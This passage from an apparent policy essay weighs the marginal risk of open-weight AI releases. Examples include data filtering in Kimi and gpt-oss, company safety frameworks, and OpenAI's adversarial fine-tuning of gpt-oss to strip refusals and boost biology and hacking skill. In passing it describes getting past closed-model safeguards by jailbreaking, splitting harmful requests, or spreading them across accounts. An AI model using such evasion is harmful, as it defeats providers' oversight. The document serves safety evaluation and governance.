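OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, with less success. It removed hazardous biosecurity material and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without these cuts. The two scored about the same on biology, though the researchers had expected o4-mini to do better.

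The most likely explanation is that halving a dataset doesn't remove a subject from it. A fact that appears in a hundred documents will still appear in about fifty after the cut, which is plenty for a large model to learn it. The comparison is also weaker evidence than the experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, because gpt-oss and o4-mini differed in more than their biology data. But it does mean that knowing a developer filtered its data isn't enough to judge what the model can do. That requires testing the finished model, preferably against a version trained without the filter.

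### The hacking filter on Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot published a comparison of this kind for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It had removed hacking material from the model's training text and from the practice tasks used later in training, while trying to keep general coding skill. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot then ran several models on its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The scores below come from Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

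| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the previous model) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filtering | 90.5% |

The filter doubled the share of tasks the new model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Without it, the model would have scored 57 points higher than Kimi K3, and the filter reduced that gain by less than 10 points. Even with the filter, Moonshot's best free hacking model completed more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

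It is less clear that the release advanced the open frontier in hacking. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open model already scored 4.7 points higher than the filtered Kimi, so the release did not advance the frontier on this test. Unfiltered Kimi would have advanced it by 4.8 points. A filter that removes only a small share of a model's total ability can still matter a great deal when two rivals are this close.

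This is only one test, though, and Moonshot designed it. An attacker who tries both models may also get further than with DeepSeek's alone. And the 81% is the score before anyone tries to undo the filter. A group with its own collection of hacking exercises could train the model further and might recover some of the missing points, but how many is unknown. Recovering half would raise the score to about 86%, level with DeepSeek's.

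### Which dangers can be separated from general ability

Hacking ability survived Moonshot's filter because so much of hacking is ordinary programming. Fixing a program and attacking it both require reading the code and finding the flaw. GLM-5.3, for example, used published fixes to build its attacks on Firefox.

OpenAI found further evidence of this when it tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking and largely failed. Most of the model's mistakes had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. Developers work hard to fix these faults because they also cause failures in ordinary office and programming tasks. A model that no longer makes these mistakes will probably be better at hacking too, even without any training in it.

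A developer could remove more of the programming material, but then the model would lose the users it was meant to win. Bengio and colleagues use coding as their example of the trade-off between safety and usefulness. This trade-off is severe for the displacement plan, because a merely good-enough model is least likely to attract users who want a coding agent. A release that leads in coding will therefore probably make more hacking ability available, with or without a filter. *Open Technical Problems* treats it as an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence. Moonshot's result suggests that it can do so only slightly.

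Fraud and propaganda are probably even harder to filter out, since a convincing scam email requires little beyond good writing. Filtering also works poorly against offensive text. In earlier studies, models trained on data filtered for toxic material were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on facts than on tendencies. A developer can remove a precise scientific fact because it comes from a few documents. A tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on any particular document, and a model may need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

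Detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens is the best candidate for filtering, because most users never need it and it comes from a limited body of specialist writing. But the filter has to be broad. *Open Technical Problems* finds that removing a whole scientific field protects more durably than removing a niche topic, perhaps because a model can work out much of the topic from the rest of the field. Broad filtering has a drawback, since the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* also discarded many harmless documents. Few people choose an open model for its knowledge of virology, though a laboratory that filtered its model this way would lose some virologists as users.

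## The reply that the capability would be free anyway

The first reply to the objection's fourth premise is that a release adds very little risk if the same capability is already free or soon will be. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek already had a free model that scored higher on Moonshot's own hacking test. Someone who wanted a hacking tool could have downloaded DeepSeek's model instead, so it's hard to blame Moonshot's release for much of what that person does.

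### Marginal risk and how to assess it

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out the usual method for assessing marginal risk. They point out that an open model can give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but so can the internet. A test in which the model gives that information therefore doesn't tell anyone whether the model makes an attack more likely. They propose six steps for finding out:

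1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
3. List the defences that exist without open models, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

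Kapoor and colleagues worked through the steps for two kinds of misuse and got opposite answers. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, even though people had long made such images with Photoshop and one automated service on Telegram had produced more than 100,000. Open image models let someone build a version for a particular victim and pass it to people with no skill. Many of these models run on a laptop, so nobody can realistically stop the models from spreading, although platforms can still remove the images.

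Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for security holes in software. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models to repair their code, and in February 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with an open model. They also assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Anyone repeating the assessment now would have to fill in the fourth step differently, because GLM-5.3 has produced working attacks on Firefox.

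When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps, they found six of them incomplete. An incomplete study can still be correct, but it doesn't by itself show that open models increase the risk. They also acknowledge that their own method covers only known dangers and can't weigh a release's risks against its benefits. It therefore can't settle the objection's fifth premise.

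The American government took up the idea the same year. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, had to report to the president on open-weight models and asked the public how to judge them. Most of those who answered favoured marginal risk, among them Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The agency counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

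- The risk is greater with public weights than with closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
- It comes from future open models over and above those already released.

The third condition is close to the objection's fourth premise. NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another one, which people who use the reply tend to leave out. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may arrive only after its release.

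In January 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps this approach but adds that a release's effect on later harm is complex to estimate and depends heavily on context.

The newest version of this reply is in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by Z.ai, a developer of leading open models, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework recommends basing the amount of scrutiny a release gets on how it compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals them should go through standardised tests, and one well below them needs only simplified evaluation and self-governance.

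This scale is a poor guide to whether a release advances the open frontier. Open models still trail the best closed ones, so the top tier is empty. If the best closed model scored 125 and the best open one scored 100, a new open model scoring 120 would raise the level of freely available capability by 20 points but still not qualify for the closest scrutiny. Besides the scale, Z.ai and Concordia AI set fixed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, and they want developers to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

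### How the baseline changes the verdict

The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose a laboratory is about to release an open model that scores 110 on a test of some dangerous skill. The best existing open model scores 100, and rivals will probably reach 110 in two months.

| Baseline | Score | What the release seems to add |
|---|---|---|
| A person with web search | 40 | 70 points |
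| The best closed model | 125 | Nothing |
| The best existing open model | 100 | 10 points |
| The open model expected in two months | 110 | Nothing, after two months |

The same release can look alarming, harmless or somewhere in between depending on the baseline, even though every number in the table is correct. Web search is a common baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that studies of weapons and hacking usually compare a model's help with what people can find online. That comparison is useful for learning whether AI models in general make an attack easier. It is of little use for judging one more release, because anyone planning an attack today can already use other models as well as a search engine.

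The existing open model is the most natural baseline for the fourth premise. It also requires the least guesswork, because people can download both models and test them. OpenAI could make this comparison for gpt-oss. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss scored about the same as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models on a test of practical biology.

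Expected models are also a legitimate baseline, because the fourth premise is about what others would have done, but the baseline has to include the chance that the forecast is wrong. If there is a 70% chance that the rival model comes out in two months and a 30% chance that it slips to six, the expected time advance is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6, or 3.2 months. A developer who uses only the most likely date will report two months and understate the advance by more than a third. These forecasts also tend to come from people who want to release and won't be held accountable if the rival model never comes out.

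### Why a closed model is a poor substitute

The closed baseline is the most tempting one to use, because a closed model has nearly always reached the capability first. If anyone can already pay to use a better model, worrying about a weaker free one may seem pointless.

But people who mean harm can't use the closed model freely. Suppose its provider catches one harmful request in twenty and closes the account each time. An attack that takes 50 requests would then have only about an 8% chance (0.95^50) of being completed on one account. A stripped model on a rented server would answer all 50 requests, and the developer wouldn't know. The real gap is smaller because people can spread the work across new accounts, though they also leave payment records and logs behind.

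Kapoor and colleagues caution against the opposite mistake of assuming that closed models are safe. People use prompts to get past their safeguards, and some providers sell fine-tuning, which can weaken the refusals. Hacking is especially hard to police, because a request to find flaws in a program may come from its owner. An open model should therefore be compared with a closed model as its provider guards it in practice. If those safeguards are weak enough, the comparison does support the reply that the capability would be free anyway.

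A provider can also withdraw a closed model it decides is too dangerous, but an open model whose release was justified by comparison with that closed model would stay in circulation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* gives this difference as its main reason for not judging open models only against whatever else is available.

Z.ai itself doesn't seem to regard hosted access and free weights as equivalent. It released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the danger of misuse. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then customers could use it through Z.ai's service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

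### Small steps from a moving baseline

The main counter-argument is that even if each release adds little, the additions accumulate when many developers reason this way. Suppose the best free model scores 100, and everyone accepts a rule that a release is fine if it scores no more than 5 points above the best model already available. Six developers then each release a model 4 points above the last one. All six releases pass, and the free level rises by 24 points to 124, though nobody had to decide whether a 24-point rise was acceptable. If the developers had measured from the original 100 and allowed a total rise of 10, the third release, at 112, would have failed.

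The harm also doesn't have to rise evenly with the score. If a novice needs a model that scores at least 120 to carry out some attack, the fifth release makes that attack possible, even though it raises the score no more than the other releases do.

This is the shifting baseline problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most mature safety-critical industries, unlike AI, judge risk against a stable baseline, and warns that total risk could rise undetected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that acceptable small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* calls it a slippery slope to decide each open-weight release by comparing it with the last.

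A defender of the rule could answer that no single developer caused the 24-point increase. That is right if all six would have published the same models whatever the others did. If the third developer had not published, the free level would have stayed at 108 until the fourth published its model at 116, and nothing after that would have changed. But if the developers follow the rule, the third release matters more, because without it the fourth developer's model would have been 8 points above the best one available, and the rule would have forbidden it. So each release adds 4 points and also allows the next developer to publish a more capable model.

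European transport regulators use a similar-sounding principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) mentions it as a precedent for marginal risk. The principle doesn't produce the same gradual rise in risk, because it allows no increase. A new railway system may also replace an old one, while a newly released model adds to those people have already downloaded.

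One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes developers as choosing between static historical standards and marginal ones. Anthropic uses a fixed date in one of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The threshold concerns whether a model could replace a scarce expert whom a weapons team would otherwise need, and Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise".

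Measured against a fixed 2023 baseline, an open model that only duplicates ten others already available would look very dangerous, even though withholding it would protect almost nobody. A developer needs the current baseline to measure what its own release adds and the fixed one to measure the combined effect of all releases. Z.ai and Concordia AI suggest something similar when they ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

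### Two developers who each point to the other

The reply can also be circular. Developers A and B each have an unreleased model that scores 110, while the best free model scores 100. A expects B to publish within a month and concludes that its own release would make the capability free at most a month sooner. B reasons the same way about A. Both then publish, as each predicted.

But suppose A and B would each have held back if they had expected the other to do so. Then the free level could have stayed at 100, and the capability was going to be free anyway only because each believed it would be. The with-and-without comparison doesn't capture this because it removes only one release at a time. If A and B publish on the same day, the free level falls by 10 points only when both releases are removed.

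This circularity can arise only if developers may count models they expect rivals to release. If they could point only to models already published, the first to release could not use a rival's model as justification. A's reasoning is sound if B has announced a date and would keep to it whatever A did, but circular if B is waiting to see what A does. A developer who relies on a forecast therefore needs to know why its rival would publish as well as when, and laboratories rarely share that kind of information.

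### What company safety frameworks allow

Some developers have written this reply into their safety frameworks, which state what they will do before releasing a dangerous model. Williams and colleagues found thirteen organisations with such a framework in October 2025, and at least six of them took other developers' models into account. The wording below dates from 2025, except for Anthropic's.

| Company | Date of wording | How other models count |
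|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may lower the security around a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model" |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It measures what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
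| Amazon | February 2025 | It measures what a model adds to public research and existing tools, such as internet search |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | It may justify going ahead partly by the risk that rivals' models already pose, under extra disclosure rules |

Under its clause, OpenAI promises not to relax anything unless it confirms that the situation has really changed, acknowledges the adjustment publicly, checks that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. The last condition limits a race to the bottom, but protections could still weaken gradually, because a company can always stay slightly more protective than a rival whose standards are falling. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it came out.

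Meta's definition is the purest form of this reply, and it fails in the case of the two developers. If A and B publish equally dangerous models, withholding only one would not prevent the catastrophe, so neither model is critical under the definition. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

Anthropic has changed its wording the most. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency". By May 2025 it was prepared to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July no longer contains that clause, but the reasoning behind it now shapes the whole document. Anthropic explains that it no longer promises to bring the risk from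 its own models down to an acceptable level whatever others do, because a careful developer that stopped alone might let the least careful ones set the pace. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

In return, if Anthropic thinks that industry-wide risk is high and still goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must publish how its models and protections compare with theirs, how that affected the decision, and what it did to press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a large absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is small. This addresses part of the shifting-baseline problem because someone has to record the total risk, but it doesn't oblige anyone to stop.

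Most of these clauses concern safeguards on closed models, which a company can tighten again when its rival does. A company can't do this after an open release, so the same reasoning should require stronger evidence there.

These frameworks also allow an open release to weaken the protections on other models. Under Google DeepMind's wording, a sufficiently capable public model can justify guarding a closed one less carefully against theft. Williams and colleagues think the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI permits a similar comparison with open models when developers set security measures. A laboratory misses this effect if it considers only how people will misuse its weights.

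### Whether it matters who does it

People use the same argument outside AI. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because someone else would otherwise take it. If the replacement would do the work equally well, the scientist's refusal doesn't make anyone safer, and a person who judges actions only by their results has to take that seriously.

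Glover was much less sympathetic to the related excuse that one's own share is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred bandits who meet a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but together they take all the beans. Glover proposed holding each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm. The six developers who each add 4 points are in much the same position as the bandits.

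Some courts have reached a similar view. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who works at five asbestos mines over a career, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. In some countries a court would hold all five liable, even though no mine could have prevented the illness by taking precautions on its own.

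These cases count against treating the reply's prediction as a complete excuse, especially when everyone involved can offer the same one. The capability may still have become free anyway, just as the worker would have become ill anyway.

### What a single developer can claim

A laboratory deciding whether to release its own model usually can't stop its rivals from releasing theirs. *Beyond the Binary* found no common standard for open releases, so one company can publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous. If an equally capable model is already freely available and runs at a similar price on similar hardware, holding another one back does little to prevent misuse. The fourth premise is then false for that release, and the objection fails, even if the model's safeguards can be removed in an afternoon.

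Williams and colleagues list three conditions for this kind of claim. Misusers must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. A release meant to displace rivals will probably make the first condition harder to meet, because its developer wants as many people as possible to hear of it. Someone who had never heard of an obscure but equally capable model might well try the famous one.

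The reply is strongest for a model that is no better than the best free one in any dangerous skill. It weakens as the model's lead grows, because the developer must then rely on forecasts of what rivals will publish, and even a good forecast only puts a bound on how long the lead will last. This is a problem for a developer who wants to win over users of coding agents, because a release probably has to be ahead of what they already use to displace it. For such a release, the fourth premise depends mostly on how quickly rivals follow.

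The reply also doesn't work for anyone who can limit several developers at once. A government that sets rules for both A and B can't say that B would have published anyway, because it controls B's decision too. Laboratories that could agree on a common limit but haven't tried can't use the reply either. It keeps some force for a national government, since an American rule, for example, would leave Chinese developers free to publish. That force is proportional to how much of the open frontier is beyond the government's reach.

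## OpenAI's test of whether gpt-oss advanced the open frontier

A developer can check whether a release would advance the open frontier by comparing the model with its rivals before publishing it. OpenAI did this in August 2025 for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released that month. It tested whether an attacker could train the model up to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices real help towards making a known biological threat. It also tested whether the release would advance what open models can do in dangerous fields, which is the objection's second premise.

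Wallace and colleagues point out that developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the models refused unsafe requests. Those figures cover only the published model, which a determined attacker will modify. OpenAI therefore modified gpt-oss as an attacker would and tested the result.

### Building the worst case

OpenAI imagined an attacker who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but who had technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. That is far more than the budget of a skilled individual acting opportunistically, which is up to $10,000 in a RAND Corporation scheme described in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. OpenAI also used its own internal training system, which it considers among the best in the field.

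OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. It first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then trained one specialised copy for biology and another for hacking.

OpenAI trained the biology copy to search the web while it worked, because browsing had raised scores on such tests before. The training material included public question sets, specialist knowledge that OpenAI had collected with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, and laboratory procedures in which gpt-oss had to find mistakes inserted by OpenAI's closed model o3. The hacking copy trained on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles where the solver breaks into a program or decodes something to recover hidden text. This copy worked at a command line with ordinary security tools.

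OpenAI chose three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and o3 for comparison. In the biology tests it used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what someone might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

### The results

OpenAI ran four biology tests itself and worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, on four more. The table gives the results for the specially trained copies. The score on professional hacking puzzles comes from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and the other results come from Wallace and colleagues.

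| Test | Skill | Compared with open rivals | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Know-how that experts rarely write down | Level with Kimi K2 | 1 point ahead |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in published lab procedures | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 | Behind |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | No clear difference from any of the three | Behind |
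| TroubleshootingBench | Finding mistakes in unpublished lab procedures | Clearly ahead | Behind |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Pathogens, molecular biology, virology, rare expertise | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing | About level |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Breaking into programs | No comparison | 3 points behind |
| Simulated networks | Complete break-ins | No comparison | Both at zero without hints |

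On most of the biology tests, the altered gpt-oss matched or slightly outscored the best open rival. OpenAI also compared the rivals with the released gpt-oss, without browsing, which is a more even comparison. On most tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the released model's level.

The exception was TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI created for this study. Scientists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used in the lab and described what would go wrong if someone made a particular mistake. The model had to identify the mistake. The procedures were unpublished and weren't available online, so no model could have learned the answers in training. Both the altered gpt-oss and the original beat the open rivals by more than chance would explain, so the lead didn't depend on the extra training. Still, every model scored below 36.4%, the level that only the top fifth of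 the human experts reached.

OpenAI's two documents give different results for tacit knowledge. Wallace and colleagues put the altered gpt-oss one point ahead of o3, but the model card ranks o3 first. The discrepancy matters very little, because the margin of error on some of these tests is several points.

#### Hacking

On hacking, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, not with other open models. It reasoned that even the best models then available, including o3, were well below the High threshold for hacking, so a model that couldn't beat o3 would also be below that threshold.

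The special training raised the score on professional puzzles slightly, by less than the margin of error. Browsing helped little, and the model didn't try it in 74% of attempts. No model succeeded unaided in any of the five simulated networks, where a complete break-in requires combining several steps.

An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. They think a well-funded group could afford this when searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably deter anyone who wants to stay unnoticed.

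These results support OpenAI's view that gpt-oss was not a very dangerous hacking tool in 2025, but they don't show whether it was ahead of DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models. OpenAI therefore drew a conclusion about the frontier only for biology, where it judged that the release might add a small amount of capability but would not substantially advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to the decision to publish.

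### How far the biology results support the conclusion

#### Extra training for one side

OpenAI gave the extra training to gpt-oss but not to its rivals, so it compared its own model's worst case with the others' ordinary performance. Suppose the altered gpt-oss scores 60 on a test and an unaltered rival scores 56. If the same training would have raised the rival to 59, the real lead is 1 point, not 4. This flaw probably makes the measured lead larger than the real one, which makes OpenAI's conclusion safer. Wallace and colleagues likewise write that most differences in the set-up should favour their model.

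The test may also have erred in the other direction, by underestimating gpt-oss's worst case. OpenAI's specialist training sets were fairly small, its tools were simple, and it didn't try training the model on the hazardous documents it had originally filtered out. A better method might have raised the score further, but an attacker could also use that method on Kimi K2, and only the difference between the models matters for the frontier. The conclusion would change if gpt-oss improved much more from such training than its rivals, which nobody can know without training them too.

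#### No published meaning for "substantially"

OpenAI didn't publish a threshold for a substantial lead. An average lead of 3 to 5 points over one rival, plus a clear lead on a single test, could reasonably count as small. But readers can't tell whether an average lead of 10 points, or clear leads on three tests, would have stopped the release or only changed how OpenAI described the results.

Harm is also hard to estimate from the scores, because they measure what the model can do by itself. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* describes a March 2026 trial in which Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave novices access to several leading models. On biosecurity tasks, these novices were about four times as accurate as others who had only web search. A similar trial with gpt-oss and Kimi K2 would have shown whether the few extra points made any difference to a person using the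 models.

#### A comparison at a single date

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the work, too late for SecureBio's tests, but OpenAI added them to its own. In the model card, OpenAI cites these two models as the reason gpt-oss didn't significantly advance the state of the art. That conclusion would have been harder to defend if OpenAI had compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek.

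R1-0528 dates from 28 May, as its name indicates, and gpt-oss came out on 5 August. The answer to whether gpt-oss advanced the open frontier therefore seems to have changed in under ten weeks, even though gpt-oss itself did not change.

This also partly answers how large the time advance was, which OpenAI did not estimate. Where an open rival had already matched gpt-oss, the time advance was zero. On TroubleshootingBench, it lasted until a later open model caught up. OpenAI could have measured its length by running that benchmark on each new open model, and the result would have been more informative about the extra opportunity for misuse than the size of the lead was.

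Because of the shifting baseline problem, Wallace and colleagues also recommend judging a model's absolute risk. The High threshold is therefore important, since it is what would stop a series of releases that each add a little risk.

### METR's review

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, as did SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. METR's reviewers saw an early draft, details of the training data and results from an attempt to alter a closed OpenAI model, o4-mini, in the same way. They made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent.

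OpenAI counts nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while the figures in METR's table add up to eight. The difference may be an urgent recommendation that METR considers only partly addressed. METR considers the other five urgent recommendations implemented. In response to those five, OpenAI added the procedures with deliberate mistakes to the training data and stated its assumptions about the attacker more clearly, among other changes.

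The recommendation that remained partly unresolved was to publish clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, taking into account test results, likely threats and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had registered internal thresholds for biology in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

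According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. An early version of ProtocolQA overestimated the models, and OpenAI had to correct it and test them again. If this one test can decide whether a model is rated High, outsiders need to know its pass mark to judge OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss fell short.

METR's task was also narrow. METR could recommend only things OpenAI could do within 14 working days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI didn't ask it to consider what might happen if someone with more resources than the imagined attacker improved the model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then publishes the result. This is a serious omission for an open model, because someone could misuse an improved version without having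 the resources to make it.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the early draft and the published paper.

### Whether later developers did the same

Z.ai and Concordia AI's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* now treats this kind of test, worst-case testing after hostile fine-tuning, as a necessary step before an open release. It also recommends that developers test other kinds of tampering, such as deleting parts of a model or merging it with another one, whereas OpenAI relied mainly on further training.

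Developers are much less consistent in what they publish. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* found in 2026 that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not disclosed which attackers they were planning for. Without that information, it is hard to say what a worst-case test of their models should include.

Moonshot published part of such a test for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It compared the model's hacking scores with those of a rival open model, which OpenAI did not do in its hacking tests. It also tested the unfiltered version, whose score is a rough guide to what an attacker might recover. That score isn't a true worst case, because an attacker who trained the model specifically for hacking might exceed it. The results are also hard to verify. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that they appeared in a launch post instead of a technical report, before the weights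 were public. Outsiders can now test the released model, but they would need the unfiltered one to check how much the filter removed.

The twelve benchmarks in Amazon's announcement of Ergo cover coding, science and office work. None of them measures how much the model could help with weapons or hacking, either as released or after an attacker had retrained it. Amazon has tests for these dangers, and Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) reported how its closed model Nova 2.0 Lite did on tests of offensive hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such tests matter more for Ergo, because Amazon can't withdraw it. The choice of models to compare it with would matter too. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) points out that Amazon doesn't compare Ergo with DeepSeek, yet a DeepSeek model had the highest score of any public model in Moonshot's hacking test.

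Nvidia and Microsoft published a set of evaluations for open-weight models in October 2026. According to Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), these measure the risks a company takes on when it deploys such a model. Scale AI used further training to make Nvidia's Nemotron models safer in four of the areas the evaluations cover. This work helps people who use a model without altering it, while OpenAI's test was about people who would alter the model.

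gpt-oss is an encouraging example for the displacement plan. By OpenAI's measurements, it added little to the biology frontier, yet Lambert and Brand's download figures showed that it was very popular for its size. We don't know how many of those users would otherwise have chosen a less safe open model.

gpt-oss is now well behind the open frontier. Even with special training, it mostly matched or trailed o3 in 2025. Given Epoch AI's four-month gap between open and closed models, the best open models now match closed ones from around August 2026, a year after gpt-oss came out. Amazon's main comparison of Ergo with seven open models left out gpt-oss. Someone looking for the most capable free model to misuse would choose a different one today, except perhaps someone limited to a single GPU, which is enough to run gpt-oss. Any harm from its small lead in 2025 would therefore mostly have come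 before other open models overtook it.

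## How soon rival open models arrive

gpt-oss kept its small lead in biology only until another developer's open model caught up. For any release that starts ahead of its open rivals, the fourth premise depends on how long that takes. A developer can't know when its rivals will publish, but it can look at the lag, the time open models have taken in the past to match closed ones. Estimates for 2026 run from about two months to about ten, depending on the subject, the test and the day of measurement.

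### Measuring the lag

Raschka measures an open model's lag from the first day that a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well to the day the open model's weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier, so its lag was 64 days.

| Open model | Lag when its weights came out |
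|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 days |

The lag depends on which day counts as the release. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Counting from 23 October would give a lag of 52 days, but that figure doesn't fit this objection because Moonshot could still block or monitor users until it published the weights.

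A single release is also a poor guide to the general pace. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) covers only the 23 open models, out of 324, that beat every earlier open model on an Artificial Analysis index. DeepSeek V3 had the longest lag of these, at 9.8 months in December 2024. DeepSeek-R1 came out less than a month later, and Raschka puts its lag at a little over four months. The two calculations use different indexes, but most of the drop probably comes from R1 being a much stronger model. By June 2026 the lags in yaroslavvb's series had fallen to between about two and three and a half months.

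### Why the lag on release day is too short

An open model's lag is shortest on the day it comes out, and grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although neither it nor Claude Fable 5.1 had changed in the meantime.

The lag can change a lot. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. If no other open model overtook it, the lag had grown to 195 days by 4 November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro cut it to 64 days.

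Kimi K3.1 Pro also brought a range of capability levels to open models at once, and the lag behind closed models differed by level. The highest level, which Fable 5.1 reached at the start of September, took 64 days. A level just above Kimi K3's, which closed models had reached in April, took up to 195 days. If closed models improved steadily in between, a level in the middle of the range took about 130 days. The lag on release day is therefore the shortest in the range, and a developer who uses it to predict when rivals will catch up will usually expect them too soon.

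### Estimates for 2026

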